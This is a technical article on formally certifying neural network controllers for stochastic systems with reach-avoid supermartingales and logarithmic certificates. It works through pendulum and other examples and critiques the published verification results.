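Errors in the loss's sampled averages don't make the method unsound, because the proof comes entirely from the verifier. A loss of zero doesn't prove that a certificate is valid, and a valid certificate may have a small positive loss. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that training can also get worse from one round to the next, since gradient descent on a neural network may not find the lowest loss.

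### Checking every state

The verifier divides the box into a grid. It checks the initial and safety conditions by using interval bound propagation to bound V over each cell that touches the initial or unsafe set. Expected decrease is harder to check because it involves the controller, the dynamics, V and an average over the noise. The verifier checks this condition only at grid points, but requires a larger decrease there so that the condition also holds between them.

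Suppose every state x is within a distance τ, the mesh, of some grid point y. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the controller and the dynamics. Moving from y to x has two effects:

- V(x) may be lower than V(y) by up to τL_V.
- The controller's action changes by at most τL_π, so state and action together change by at most τ(1 + L_π). The next state then changes by at most τL_f(1 + L_π), and V at the next state by at most τL_V L_f(1 + L_π).

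Both effects can reduce the fall. Their sum is τK, where

K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

The verifier therefore requires the average of V after one step from y to be less than V(y) − τK. It checks this condition at the corners of every cell that is at least partly outside the target and where V might be below 1/(1 − p).

To bound the average, the verifier divides the noise into cells and multiplies an upper bound on V in each cell by a weight. The main text of Žikelić and colleagues uses the cell's probability as the weight, but the formula in their appendix uses its volume. For the pendulum's two disturbances the volumes add up to 4, so even a function that equals 1 everywhere would get an "average" of 4. The volume formula works for noise that is uniform over a region of volume 1. Badings and colleagues give the formula with probabilities, which also works for the triangular noise.

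A grid point can fail the check even if V falls there on average. Suppose V is 2 at some point, its average after one step is 1.9, and K is 700. With a mesh of 0.001, the margin τK is 0.7, so the point fails. With a mesh of 0.0001, the margin is 0.07 and the point passes, but using this mesh over the whole pendulum box would take a hundred times as many points.

The verifier can save work by splitting only the cells that fail. A point that fails even with the margin set to zero is a genuine counterexample, and a finer grid won't help. Chatterjee and colleagues describe splitting to any depth, but report that the 2022 program split each failing cell at most once. The verifier adds the counterexamples to the learner's list of sample states, and the next round begins with a finer grid. The loop ends when a certificate passes all the checks or time runs out.

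### Rescaling the certificate

A certificate that passes often proves a slightly higher probability than the threshold it was trained for. To find this higher bound, Žikelić and colleagues subtract the lowest value of V from the whole function, then divide so that the highest value on the initial set is exactly 1. Suppose V is at least 0.2 everywhere, at most 0.9 on the initial set and at least 10 on the unsafe set. Before rescaling, the certificate proves a probability of at least 90%. Rescaling raises the unsafe level to (10 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 14 and the bound to 1 − 1/14, or about 92.9%.

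The paper's formula calculates the new bound from the lowest rescaled value of V on the unsafe set. This is sound only if V decreases on average wherever its rescaled value is at most this minimum. The verifier has checked this decrease only up to the original level 1/(1 − p), which may differ from the minimum.

The walk gives a counterexample. Let V take the values 0, 1, 4, 5 and 1,000 on positions 0 to 4, with a threshold of 75%, so that the level is 4. The average value after one step is 0.8 from position 1 and 1.8 from position 2, so V falls on average at both. Positions 3 and 4 are exempt because their values are above the level. All four conditions hold, and V correctly proves a probability of at least 75%. Rescaling changes nothing, because the lowest value is already 0 and the initial value is 1. But the formula gives 1 − 1/1,000 = 99.9%, above the true probability of 98.8%.

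The fix is either to check expected decrease again up to the new level or to compute the improved bound from the rescaled old level. The paper mentions neither step. Its published bounds are not round numbers, which suggests they come from the rescaling formula. Their validity may therefore depend on whether the program rechecked expected decrease up to the new level.

### The first experiment

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on the pendulum and two other tasks, which later work has reused as benchmarks.

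The first of these is a system with two state variables and one action, again limited to between −1 and 1:

x₁' = x₁ + 0.045x₂ + 0.45u + 0.01w₁

x₂' = 0.9x₂ + 0.5u + 0.005w₂.

x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and the target is the square where both are within 0.2 of zero. Runs start just to the left or right of the target, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.25 away from zero and x₂ within 0.1 of zero. The unsafe states are two strips at the left and right edges, where x₁ is at least 1.4 away from zero and x₂ is zero or has the same sign as x₁.

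In the collision avoidance task, an agent moves in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. It starts near the left or right edge and has to reach a small central square without touching the obstacle at the top or the one at the bottom. The agent loses control near an obstacle and gets pulled in. Noise moves the agent by up to 0.05 in each direction per step. The printed equations probably contain an error, because if actions are limited to 1 as in the other tasks, the lower obstacle pulls an agent at the centre about four times as hard as the agent can push back.

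For each task, the experimenters trained the controller with 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, then ran the loop for up to three hours. They tried several thresholds and reported the highest probability they could prove. For comparison, they adapted their own earlier method, which trains a ranking supermartingale. They ran it without any safety requirement, rescaled the result to be at most 1 on the initial set, and computed a reach-avoid bound from its lowest value on the unsafe set. This bound is sound because a ranking supermartingale decreases on average everywhere outside the target.

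| Task | Ranking supermartingale | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

For the pendulum, a bound of 47.9% requires V to be 1.9 times as high on the unsafe set as its maximum on the initial set, while a bound of 92.1% requires it to be 12.7 times as high.

Nothing in the ranking method favours a large ratio, because the method only requires V to fall by ε per step. The average time to reach the target, suitably scaled, meets this requirement, and it may be only about twice as long from an unsafe state as from an initial one. The certificate V(i) = i for the walk is of this kind, since each position further from the target adds the same average time, and it proves only 75%. Training for both goals at once raises V on the unsafe set, while the decrease condition limits how steep V can be. The result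 is more like the exponential certificate that proves 97.5%. The learner can also change the controller to keep the system further from the unsafe set.

A ranking supermartingale must also decrease in expectation inside the unsafe set, so it exists only if the controller can recover from every failure and reach the target with probability 1. A RASM doesn't have to decrease there, because a run that enters the unsafe set has already failed. This difference may explain the failed collision avoidance test, where an agent inside an obstacle may never get out, although the paper gives no reason for the result.

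The table gives one figure per method and task, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The paper gives no simulated success rates for the certified controllers, so readers can't tell how far the bounds are below the true probabilities. The method also depends heavily on the quality of the starting controller. It could neither certify nor repair a pendulum controller trained for only 20 iterations of reinforcement learning.

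### A pendulum certificate by hand

In the 2D system, a simple controller that applies an action of −0.2 on the right and +0.2 on the left takes every initial state into the target in one step, whatever the noise. The best possible reach-avoid probability is therefore 100%, compared with the certified 93.3%.

The same is true of the pendulum. Consider the controller

u = −(θ/2 + 0.9v + 0.75 sin θ)/8.

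The controller cancels the effects of gravity and the old velocity, so the new velocity is v' = −θ/2 + 0.02w₁. The next angle is then 0.975θ plus noise of at most 0.011. If the rod starts within 0.3 of upright, it never leans by more than 0.44, so it never reaches the unsafe angle of 0.6. Outside the target range of angles, the lean shrinks by at least 0.005 per step on average, so the rod reaches the target with probability 1.

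A RASM for this controller is

V(θ, v) = 14,800θ⁸ + 0.29v².

V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 248 on the unsafe set, which gives a lower bound of 99.6% on the reach-avoid probability. Calculating the average of V after one step shows that V falls on average everywhere outside the target. The smallest fall is at θ = 0.2 and v = 0, from 0.038 to an average of 0.034.

The grid check would still be impractical for this certificate. Even with V capped at 248, its slope reaches 3,300 near the unsafe set. One unit of action changes the next velocity by 8 and the next angle by 0.4, so L_f is 8.4, and the controller's Lipschitz constant is about 0.16. These values give a K of about 35,000. To detect a fall of 0.0036, the grid would need a mesh of about one ten-millionth, or roughly 200 trillion points.

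The check takes this much computation because it uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole box. The slope of V near the unsafe set determines the margin everywhere, including near the target, where V is almost flat and falls least. A network that passes must therefore have a gentle slope everywhere, which makes it hard for V to reach a high level on the unsafe set. Badings and colleagues later reduced this conflict with logarithmic certificates, in which the network is trained on the logarithm of V.

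### Runs that leave the box

The proof assumes that the next state always lies in the box, and the hand-built controller satisfies this assumption. From anywhere in the box, the next angle is within 0.694 of zero and the next velocity within 0.37, both inside the limit of 0.7.

A trained network may not keep the state inside the box. If θ is 0.4, v is 0.5 and the motor is off, gravity alone brings the next velocity to 0.74, which puts the state outside the box but not in the unsafe set. In the collision avoidance task, some runs start exactly on the edge, and the noise can push them out at the first step unless the controller moves inwards by at least 0.05.

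The certificate network still gives a value for a state outside the box, and the verifier's average can include this value. But the verifier has not checked that V falls on average from such a state. If V is low there, leaving the box counts as progress towards the target even when the rod is about to tip over. The frozen process X is then not guaranteed to be a supermartingale, so the bound doesn't follow.

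One way to close the gap is to use interval bounds on the controller's output to prove that no run leaves the box. Another is to treat every exit as a failure by replacing V outside the box with a value of at least 1/(1 − p), which keeps the proof valid but lowers the bound if exits are likely. A third is to have the model push the state back to the edge of the box, but the guarantee then applies to a rod that physically stops there. Žikelić and colleagues state the assumption but describe none of these measures, so the 92.1% is a proven bound for the pendulum as printed in the paper only if their controller keeps the state in the box or their program accounts for exits.

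## A pendulum controller that could not be certified or repaired

The pendulum controller with the 92.1% bound went through 100 iterations of reinforcement learning before the learner-verifier loop began. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues stopped pre-training after 20 iterations, or 600 simulated runs instead of 3,000. They first froze the less-trained policies and used the loop to train only the certificate, to see whether it could certify the controllers as they stood. They then trained the policy and certificate together, so that the loop could repair the policy while searching for a proof.

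| Task | 20 iterations, policy frozen | 20 iterations, trained together | 100 iterations, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | Failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) | 93.3% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) | 90.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | Failed (7 rounds) | Failed (7 rounds) | 92.1% |

The last column repeats the results of the first experiment for comparison.

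Every failure in the table is a timeout at the three-hour limit, after which the algorithm returns "Unknown". This does not refute the policy, since a controller that succeeds in 99% of runs could also time out and be listed as "Failed". Žikelić and colleagues describe the policies in this experiment as unsafe, but they report no simulated success rates for them.

### The authors' explanation

Žikelić and colleagues conclude from the pendulum's failure that their algorithm needs a decent starting policy. The pendulum results fit this explanation, since the same loop succeeded after 100 iterations of pre-training and failed after 20. The collision avoidance results also fit, since the bound was lower after the shorter pre-training. The 2D system does not fit, since its bound was higher after 20 iterations than after 100. Each entry is a single figure with no repeated runs, so readers cannot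 tell how much of any of these differences is due to chance.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning with a reward tailored to the task is not enough, and that the loop has to correct the policy before a guarantee is possible. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they never froze a policy that had received the full 100 iterations. Certifying such a policy would have shown that longer pre-training was enough, while another failure might have meant that the problem was with certifying frozen policies in general.

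The two successful repairs are also ambiguous, because joint training can make a policy safer, but it can also make an already safe policy easier to verify, for example by lowering its Lipschitz constant. Simulating each policy before and after the repair would have shown which happened.

### Two reasons the pendulum may be harder

The pendulum's motor is very strong for the size of its state space. A change of 0.1 in the action changes the next velocity by 0.8, more than the distance from rest to the edge of the box (0.7). In the 2D system, the same change moves each coordinate by at most 0.05 in a box that extends 1.5 from zero.

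This matters during pre-training because the reinforcement learning algorithm explores by adding random noise to the policy's actions. The noise's standard deviation starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 by iteration 50. If it falls linearly, it is still about 0.33 at iteration 20, so a typical exploratory action changes the pendulum's velocity by 2.6. A policy that stops training at that point has trained on very little data in which the rod is nearly balanced, whereas 100 iterations of training include 50 at the lowest noise level. This would support the authors' explanation and account for the pendulum being the task that failed.

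However, the strong motor makes verification harder. The verifier's safety margin is proportional to K, which grows with the Lipschitz constant L_f of the dynamics. The constants that Badings and colleagues list give an L_f of 8.4 for the pendulum and 1 for the 2D system. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certificates are equally steep, K is about six times as large for the pendulum. The grid then has to be six times as fine along each axis, which takes about 35 times as many points. The verifier could therefore run out of time on a good pendulum policy, even though a similar policy for the 2D system would pass.

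### Four causes of a failed proof

A timeout can have at least four causes:

- The policy is unsafe, meaning that its true reach-avoid probability is below the threshold from some initial state.
- The policy meets the threshold, but no certificate of the chosen form exists.
- A valid certificate exists and the learner may even have found it, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to confirm it.
- Training stalls, or time runs out, before the learner finds a valid certificate.

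Simulation is the natural way to test whether a policy is unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 80% and only 700 of 1,000 runs from one initial state succeed. If the true probability were 80%, the success rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a result ten points too low would be almost impossible. Runs that are still undecided when the simulation stops should count as successes, since they might yet reach the target. A formal refutation can use the most favourable probabilities that an interval model allows to compute an upper bound on the success probability. If that bound is below the threshold, the policy fails.

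If simulated runs nearly always succeed, the next step is to examine the states where the last certificate failed its checks. Badings and colleagues use the term "hard violations" for genuine counterexamples, which a finer grid cannot remove. Confirming a hard violation of the expected decrease condition requires a lower bound on the average next value, because the usual upper bound might be too loose. If the remaining violations all disappear when the margins shrink, the bounds are the problem. A hard violation rules out that certificate, but the policy may still have a valid one.

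Loose bounds have caused failures on this pendulum. Badings and colleagues ran several versions of the loop on policies pre-trained in the same way, with ten random seeds per version and a limit of 30 minutes. A version failed if three or more seeds timed out. Their baseline, which resembles the 2022 verifier, proved 80% in an average of 721 seconds but failed at 90%. When they changed only the method for bounding Lipschitz constants, the loop proved 90% in 191 seconds but failed at 95%. When they instead switched to logarithmic certificates and kept the old Lipschitz bounds, the loop proved every threshold they tried, up to 99.9999%. So when one verifier cannot certify a pendulum policy at 90%, another may still do so easily.

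Repeating the run with other seeds, more time or different training settings can reveal stalled training. Badings and colleagues did something similar with 12 kinds of starting policy for the pendulum, from four reinforcement learning algorithms and three lengths of pre-training. At a threshold of 99.9999%, five of the 12 kinds failed with one pair of settings for the learner's loss, while all 12 succeeded with another. The pairs differed in the weight on the expected decrease term and in the margin that the learner had to achieve during training. The pair that worked for the pendulum failed on some of the longest-trained policies for other tasks.

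These results also cast doubt on the idea that longer training gives a better starting policy. Under the worse settings, policies trained for a million steps failed with three of the four algorithms, but those trained for 10,000 steps failed with only one. Badings and colleagues suggest that long training may over-optimise the reward. Their program differs from the 2022 one in several ways, so the results don't disprove the earlier explanation, but they show that the amount of pre-training is a poor measure of how suitable a policy is for certification.

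To help narrow down the causes, one could freeze the hand-built pendulum controller from the previous section and run the 2022 loop on it with a threshold of 90%. This controller never fails, and it has a RASM that proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 99.6%. If the loop timed out, the cause could not be an unsafe policy or the absence of a RASM, which would leave the network, the verifier and the training. If the loop succeeded, the policy with 20 iterations would again be a more likely cause.

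### When the form of the certificate is wrong

A system with a single state variable shows how a safe controller can lack a certificate of the chosen form. Let

x' = 0.5x + w,

where w is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Runs start within 0.5 of zero, the target is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and states more than 1 from zero are unsafe. No run ever becomes unsafe, because a state within 0.5 of zero moves to one within 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.

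Every run also reaches the target with probability 1. By symmetry, it is enough to consider positive x:

- If x is between 0.2 and 0.5, a disturbance of −0.2 takes it straight into the target. The other disturbance takes it to between 0.3 and 0.45, where it gets the same chance again.
- If x is between 0.1 and 0.2, a disturbance of +0.2 takes it to between 0.25 and 0.3, and a disturbance of −0.2 then takes it into the target.

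From any initial state outside the target, the run therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of reaching it within two steps. The probability that it has not reached the target after 2k steps is at most 0.75 to the power k, which tends to zero as k grows.

The obvious certificate is the distance from zero, V(x) = |x|. Its average after one step is easy to calculate.

| x | Possible next distances from zero | Average | Change in V |
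|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 or 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.125 or 0.275 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 or 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 or 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 or 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

V falls on average only where |x| is greater than 0.2, because closer to zero the noise pushes the state outwards more strongly than the controller pulls it in. V can prove that runs reach a slightly larger target, such as the interval from −0.21 to 0.21, but not the actual target. If the noise doubles to ±0.4, V falls only where |x| is greater than 0.4, although every run still avoids the unsafe set and reaches the original target with probability 1.

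From x = 0.12, both possible next states are further from zero. Any function that grows with the distance from zero must therefore rise at this state, so no certificate of this form exists. Rescaling V, squaring it or raising it to a higher power doesn't help, because the result still grows with the distance from zero.

A valid certificate needs a different shape. The average time to the target is two steps if |x| is between 0.2 and 0.5, but four steps if |x| is between 0.1 and 0.2. A run just outside the target usually has to move away before it can enter it, so the certificate should be higher there than further out. One function that works has the following values and is linear between them.

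| Distance from zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

V falls by at least 0.5 on average at every state outside the target and within distance 1 of zero. Dividing V by 4 makes its largest value on the initial set 1 and its value at the unsafe boundary (distance 1) 3, which proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. Raising the boundary value before division from 12 to 400 preserves the decrease and proves a probability of at least 99%, but it makes V much steeper, and steeper functions need finer grids.

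A neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can represent this V exactly because the V consists of straight lines, but training may not find it. A learner that has settled on a bowl-shaped function may keep making small adjustments to the bowl, and to an observer this looks the same as a training problem.

A linear program can prove that no certificate of a restricted form exists. Suppose V is a weighted sum of fixed functions and must decrease on average everywhere outside the target. At any given state, each condition on V is then a linear inequality in the weights. If no weights satisfy the inequalities at a few hundred chosen states, no certificate of this form exists. This test doesn't apply to neural networks because they are not linear in their weights, so the practical options are to try a larger network or another kind of certificate.

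Some kinds of certificate are guaranteed to exist whenever the true probability is strictly above the threshold. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that Bai Xue, a member of the team, introduced earlier. The function v is 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set, and elsewhere it equals a discount factor γ times the average of v at the next state. With γ below 1, v never exceeds the reach-avoid probability, and it approaches that probability as γ approaches 1. In the example above, γ = 0.99 proves a probability of at least 96.1% from every initial state, and γ = 0.999 proves at least 99.6%. This v may still be hard to learn because it jumps at 0.1 and 0.2. A continuous network could only approximate it and would need some slack in the conditions.

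The noise is unlikely to explain a missing certificate for the pendulum. In Badings and colleagues' version, it changes the angle by at most 0.011 and the velocity by at most 0.02 per step, while the target extends 0.2 from zero in both directions.

### How joint training can spoil a policy

Once the loop begins, the policy is no longer trained on the reward it used to learn to balance the rod. It is trained only on the expected decrease term, which it shares with the certificate, and the penalty on its own Lipschitz constant. Both can make its behaviour worse.

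The learner can reduce the expected decrease term by changing the policy's actions so that they lead to states where the certificate is already low. This helps only if the certificate is low in the right places. Suppose an early certificate is lowest at a lean of 0.4, outside the target. Training then pushes the policy to tilt the rod to 0.4. The verifier will later find counterexamples around that angle and the certificate will change, but by then the policy may no longer be able to balance the rod.

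To prevent this, Žikelić and colleagues use an auxiliary loss term that favours certificates with their lowest point inside the target. They write in the main text that the term sometimes helps to keep the policy from diverging, but in the appendix they write without qualification that it prevents divergence. They report no comparison with the term switched off.

The Lipschitz penalty makes the policy respond less sharply to the state. A smaller Lipschitz constant makes verification easier, but a controller that responds too weakly can't hold the rod up. For a pendulum controller that reacts only to the angle, u = −kθ, gravity adds 0.75θ to the next velocity near upright and the motor subtracts 8kθ, so k must be greater than about 0.094. If k is greater than about 0.26, some initial states can leave the box on the first step. This range is narrow, and an update that would barely matter in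 the 2D system can take the pendulum controller out of it.

Simulating the policy after every round would reveal this kind of damage. If the success rate falls over successive rounds, training is making the policy worse, and a smaller learning rate for the policy or a few rounds with the policy frozen may help. If the rate stays high, the failure has another cause.

### Training for the reach-avoid probability itself

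Reinforcement learning that directly maximizes the reach-avoid probability might produce a better starting policy. Žikelić and colleagues pre-train with a reward of +1 for each step in the target and −1 for each step in the unsafe set, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Suppose every run stays in whichever of the two sets it reaches first. A policy that reaches the target at step 5 in 90% of runs, and the unsafe set at step 5 in the rest, has an average total reward of about 76. A policy that succeeds in 99% of runs but takes 30 steps to reach either set averages only about 73. Training would therefore favor the first policy, even though it fails ten times as often.

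Pan and colleagues propose an algorithm called RAPCPO (Reach-Avoid Probability-Constrained Policy Optimization). It tries to minimise a running cost, such as energy use, while keeping the reach-avoid probability above a threshold. One of its networks learns a function V that satisfies

V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γ × the average of V(x')}}.

For some positive number M, g is −M on the target and positive elsewhere, and h is M on the unsafe set and −M elsewhere. Wherever the exact solution V is negative, the reach-avoid probability is provably at least −V/M. The designer can let g vary outside the target, which gives the learner information before it first reaches the target.

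The bound is conservative because each failure lowers it twice, once as a missing success and once as a penalty. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 90% and to the unsafe set with probability 10%. The average of V at the next state is then −0.9M + 0.1M = −0.8M, so the bound is at most 80%. The discount also weakens the bound when runs are long. With γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, a policy that always succeeds after 500 steps gets a bound of only about 61%.

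RAPCPO compensates for the discount by dividing the bound by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the target. A separate network learns this average. Pan and colleagues state that the result is not a certified bound. It would never exceed the true probability if the learned values were exact, but errors in either network can make it too high. In states where the estimate is below the threshold, the algorithm trains the controller only to reach the target safely. In other states it also trains the controller to reduce the cost, and if the two aims conflict, it removes the part of each aim's update that works against the other aim.

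Pan and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, with a threshold of 50%. Two tasks, which used a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a two-legged one (HalfCheetah), had 10% Gaussian noise on the actions. The other two, a robot driving to a goal (PointGoal) and a fixed-wing aircraft (FixedWing), had no noise. To test the new equation for V, they also trained policies with the simpler discounted function v described above, using the same number of training iterations and the same compensation for long runs.

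| Task | Noise | Success rate with v | Success rate with the new V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| PointGoal | No | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | No | 47.1% | 87.6% |

They attribute the difference to the sparse signal from v, which gives the learner no information until a run reaches the target. RAPCPO also did better than RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for noise-free systems. With equal training, RAPCPO's success rate was 78.5% on PointGoal and 88.7% on FixedWing, compared with 62.3% and 74.0% for RC-PPO.

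These rates come from simulated runs of trained policies and give no guarantee for every initial state. Pan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but only for finite models and to a locally optimal policy for the estimated objective, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained policy meets the threshold. Even the policy with the best rate in the table fails in more than one run in twenty, and the HalfCheetah policy fails in about one in five.

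The method has not been tested on the noisy pendulum where the 2022 loop failed. Pan and colleagues tested it on a pendulum without noise, where RAPCPO and RC-PPO achieved similar success rates. Two features of the method might also make its policies harder to certify. It rewards low cost, which may reduce the distance a policy keeps from the unsafe set, and its training objective doesn't penalise large Lipschitz constants. One could set the cost to zero and add such a penalty.

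Pan and colleagues did not try to certify their policies. A direct test would be to pre-train pendulum policies with RAPCPO and with the 2022 reward for the same number of simulated runs, measure their success rates, and run the same learner-verifier loop on all of them. Repeating this for several seeds, both with the policy frozen and with joint training, would show whether the failed pendulum controller needed a better starting policy.

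## Proving probabilities as high as 99.9999%

The 92.1% bound that Žikelić and colleagues proved for the pendulum still allows one run in 13 to fail. A safety-critical machine may need a failure rate nearer one in a million, but their method can't get close to that on this task because the certificate would have to be too steep. Badings and colleagues presented a way round this at the 2025 Computer Aided Verification conference. They train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate and compute tighter bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant.

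### Why a high threshold needs a steep certificate

A RASM is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states. If the closest initial and unsafe states are a distance D apart, the certificate has to climb the whole difference within that distance. Its Lipschitz constant therefore satisfies

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / D.

The pendulum's initial square ends at a lean of 0.3 and the unsafe strips begin at 0.6, so the distance D between them is 0.3. A threshold of 90% needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 9/0.3 = 30, and a threshold of 99.9999% needs at least 999,999/0.3, or about 3.3 million. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) penalizes large Lipschitz constants so that the verifier can use a wider mesh, but neither this penalty nor any other improvement in training can reduce the constant below these minimums.

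A steep certificate takes a lot of computation to check. The verifier requires V to fall by more than τK at each grid point, where τ is the mesh and K is proportional to L_V. On the initial set, V is at most 1 and can't go below zero, so the check can succeed there only if τK is below 1. A Lipschitz constant of 0.47 is typical of the pendulum policies that Badings and colleagues certified. For a policy with that constant, under their sharpest formula for K, proving a probability of 90% requires about 6,000 grid points in the part of the initial set outside the target, and proving 99.9999% requires about 70 trillion.

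### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

Badings and colleagues call their certificate a logarithmic RASM, or logRASM. Write A(x) for the natural logarithm of the average of exp(V) after one step from x. A continuous function V, which may now be negative, is a logRASM if it satisfies three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state.
- There is a number ε > 0 such that A(x) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target with V(x) < ln(1/(1 − p)).

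For 99.9999%, the level ln(1/(1 − p)) is only 13.8, whereas a RASM has to reach a million. The minimum Lipschitz constant for the pendulum becomes ln(1/(1 − p))/0.3, which is about 7.7 at 90% and 46 at 99.9999%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99.9999% therefore multiplies the minimum by six, instead of by 110,000 with a RASM.

The exponential of a logRASM is an ordinary RASM, so the old proof still gives the probability bound. Exponentiating the first two conditions gives exp(V) ≤ 1 on the initial set and exp(V) ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set, and an exponential is never negative. The third condition becomes

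average of exp(V) after one step ≤ exp(V(x)) × e^(−ε).

So exp(V) shrinks on average by a fixed percentage per step, while a RASM has to fall by a fixed amount. A fixed percentage is enough because V is continuous on a closed and bounded state space, so it has a minimum v. The average fall is then at least e^v × (1 − e^(−ε)), which is positive and doesn't depend on x.

In the walk on positions 0 to 4, the linear function V(i) = (i − 1) ln 3 is a logRASM. Its exponential takes the values 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27, and the average after one step is always 13/15 of the current value. This logRASM proves a success probability of 1 − 1/27, about 96.3%, from position 1. Lowering V(0) to −20 and setting V at positions 1 to 4 to the logarithms of 1, 4, 13 and 40 gives the same 97.5% bound as the earlier certificate.

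In a longer walk, where the unsafe position is 20 instead of 4, the line still rises by only 1.1 per position and ends at 20.9. The exponential of the line ends above a billion and rises by 775 million in the last step.

### The condition on the grid

A computer still has to check the third condition at finitely many points. For a grid point y, let V_low(y) be a lower bound on V over the cell around y, which the verifier gets from interval bound propagation. The grid condition is

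A(y) < V_low(y) − τK, with K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1).

The 2022 formula for K had an extra L_V because V may be lower elsewhere in the cell than at y. Here V_low accounts for this instead, usually with a smaller loss.

To see why the condition is enough, let x be any state in the cell around y. Under the same disturbance, V at the next state from x exceeds V at the next state from y by at most τK, so exp(V) is at most e^(τK) times as large. This holds for every disturbance, so it also holds for the average of exp(V) over disturbances. The grid condition puts the average from y below e^(−τK) × exp(V_low(y)), so the average from x is below exp(V_low(y)), which is at most exp(V(x)). Because the grid has finitely many points, there is a smallest margin by which they satisfy the condition, and this margin gives the ε.

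One could instead treat exp(V) as an ordinary RASM and apply the old check to it. Capped at 1/(1 − p), it has a Lipschitz constant up to 1/(1 − p) times that of V, and the old check would use this worst case everywhere. Badings and colleagues compare the two at a point where V_low is 5 and the threshold is 99.99%. (They print K' = 20 for the larger constant and give no mesh, but their results require K = 20, K' = 200,000 and a mesh of 0.001.) The average of exp(V) after one step then has to be below

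- e^5 − 0.001 × 200,000 = 148.4 − 200 = −51.6 under the old check;
- e^(5 − 0.02) = 145.5 under the new one.

An average of exponentials cannot be negative, so the old check must fail at this mesh, however good the certificate is. Raising its limit to 145.5 would require a mesh of about 0.000015, which is 68 times finer along each axis and has about 4,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

The new condition is always weaker than the old one. Since e^(−t) is at least 1 − t, its limit is at least exp(V_low) − exp(V_low) × τK, and exp(V_low) is below 1/(1 − p) wherever the check applies. Most of the gain is near the initial set, where V is about 0 and the old check needs a mesh 10,000 times finer than the new one does, compared with 68 times finer at V_low = 5. The old check bases the margin for states near the initial set on the slope of exp(V) near the unsafe set, whereas the new margin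 is a percentage of the local value.

### Why the decrease condition is harder, and why that costs little

For a given function V, the logarithmic decrease condition is harder to satisfy than the ordinary one because, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. Suppose V rises by 2 or falls by 3 with equal probability. Its average falls by 0.5, but the average of exp(V) is multiplied by (e² + e⁻³)/2, or about 3.7, so A(x) is about 1.3 above V(x). The paper describes the logarithmic condition as easier to satisfy in one sentence. That must be a slip, since the sentence relies on this same inequality and the next one begins with "Nevertheless" and gives the smaller threshold as the compensating advantage.

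The comparison is a little misleading, though, because the two methods don't use the same V. If a RASM is positive everywhere, its logarithm is a logRASM, and the exponential of a logRASM is a RASM. The logarithmic condition on V is therefore the old requirement on exp(V), and the new method can prove almost everything the old one could. The logarithm reduces the range of values the network has to learn from a million to 14, and it changes the margin that the grid check adds.

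The pendulum shows how small the cost can be. The controller built by hand earlier cancels gravity and the old velocity, so that the next angle is 0.975θ and the next velocity is −θ/2, plus noise. A logRASM for it is

V(θ, v) = 47.3|θ| + 1.2|v| − 14.55.

V is at most 0 on the initial set and at least 13.83 on the unsafe set, just above the 13.82 that a threshold of 99.9999% requires. Outside the target, A is at least 0.06 below V, so exp(V) shrinks by at least about 6% per step. The Lipschitz constant of 47.3 is close to the minimum of 46. Four ReLU units can represent V exactly.

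The RASM for the same controller in the earlier section proved a probability of 99.6% and would have needed about 200 trillion grid points. This logRASM needs about 110 million with the same formula for K.

Jensen's inequality limits how steep V can be. Just outside the target, at θ = 0.2 and v = 0, V falls by about 0.12 on average, but noise offsets 0.02 of that fall in A. For small fluctuations, this offset is about half the variance of V after one step. Multiplying V by 7 multiplies the average fall by 7, but the offset grows much faster. The average of exp(7V) then rises by about 3% at that point, so 7V isn't a logRASM. Much stronger noise would lower the limit on steepness.

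### Tighter Lipschitz constants

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's constant because it ignores how strongly each neuron affects the output. In the small network from earlier, the two hidden ReLU neurons receive 4x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the output is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's. The layers' constants are 5 and 2, so their product is 10, but the network's true constant is 4.

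The 5 comes from x₁. A unit change in x₁ changes the first neuron by 4 and the second by 1, and the plain calculation adds these changes with equal weight. But the first neuron affects the output only half as much as the second, so Badings and colleagues give it a weight of 1/2 when they measure changes in the hidden layer. A unit change in x₁ then counts as 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, and the bound drops to 3 × 2 = 6.

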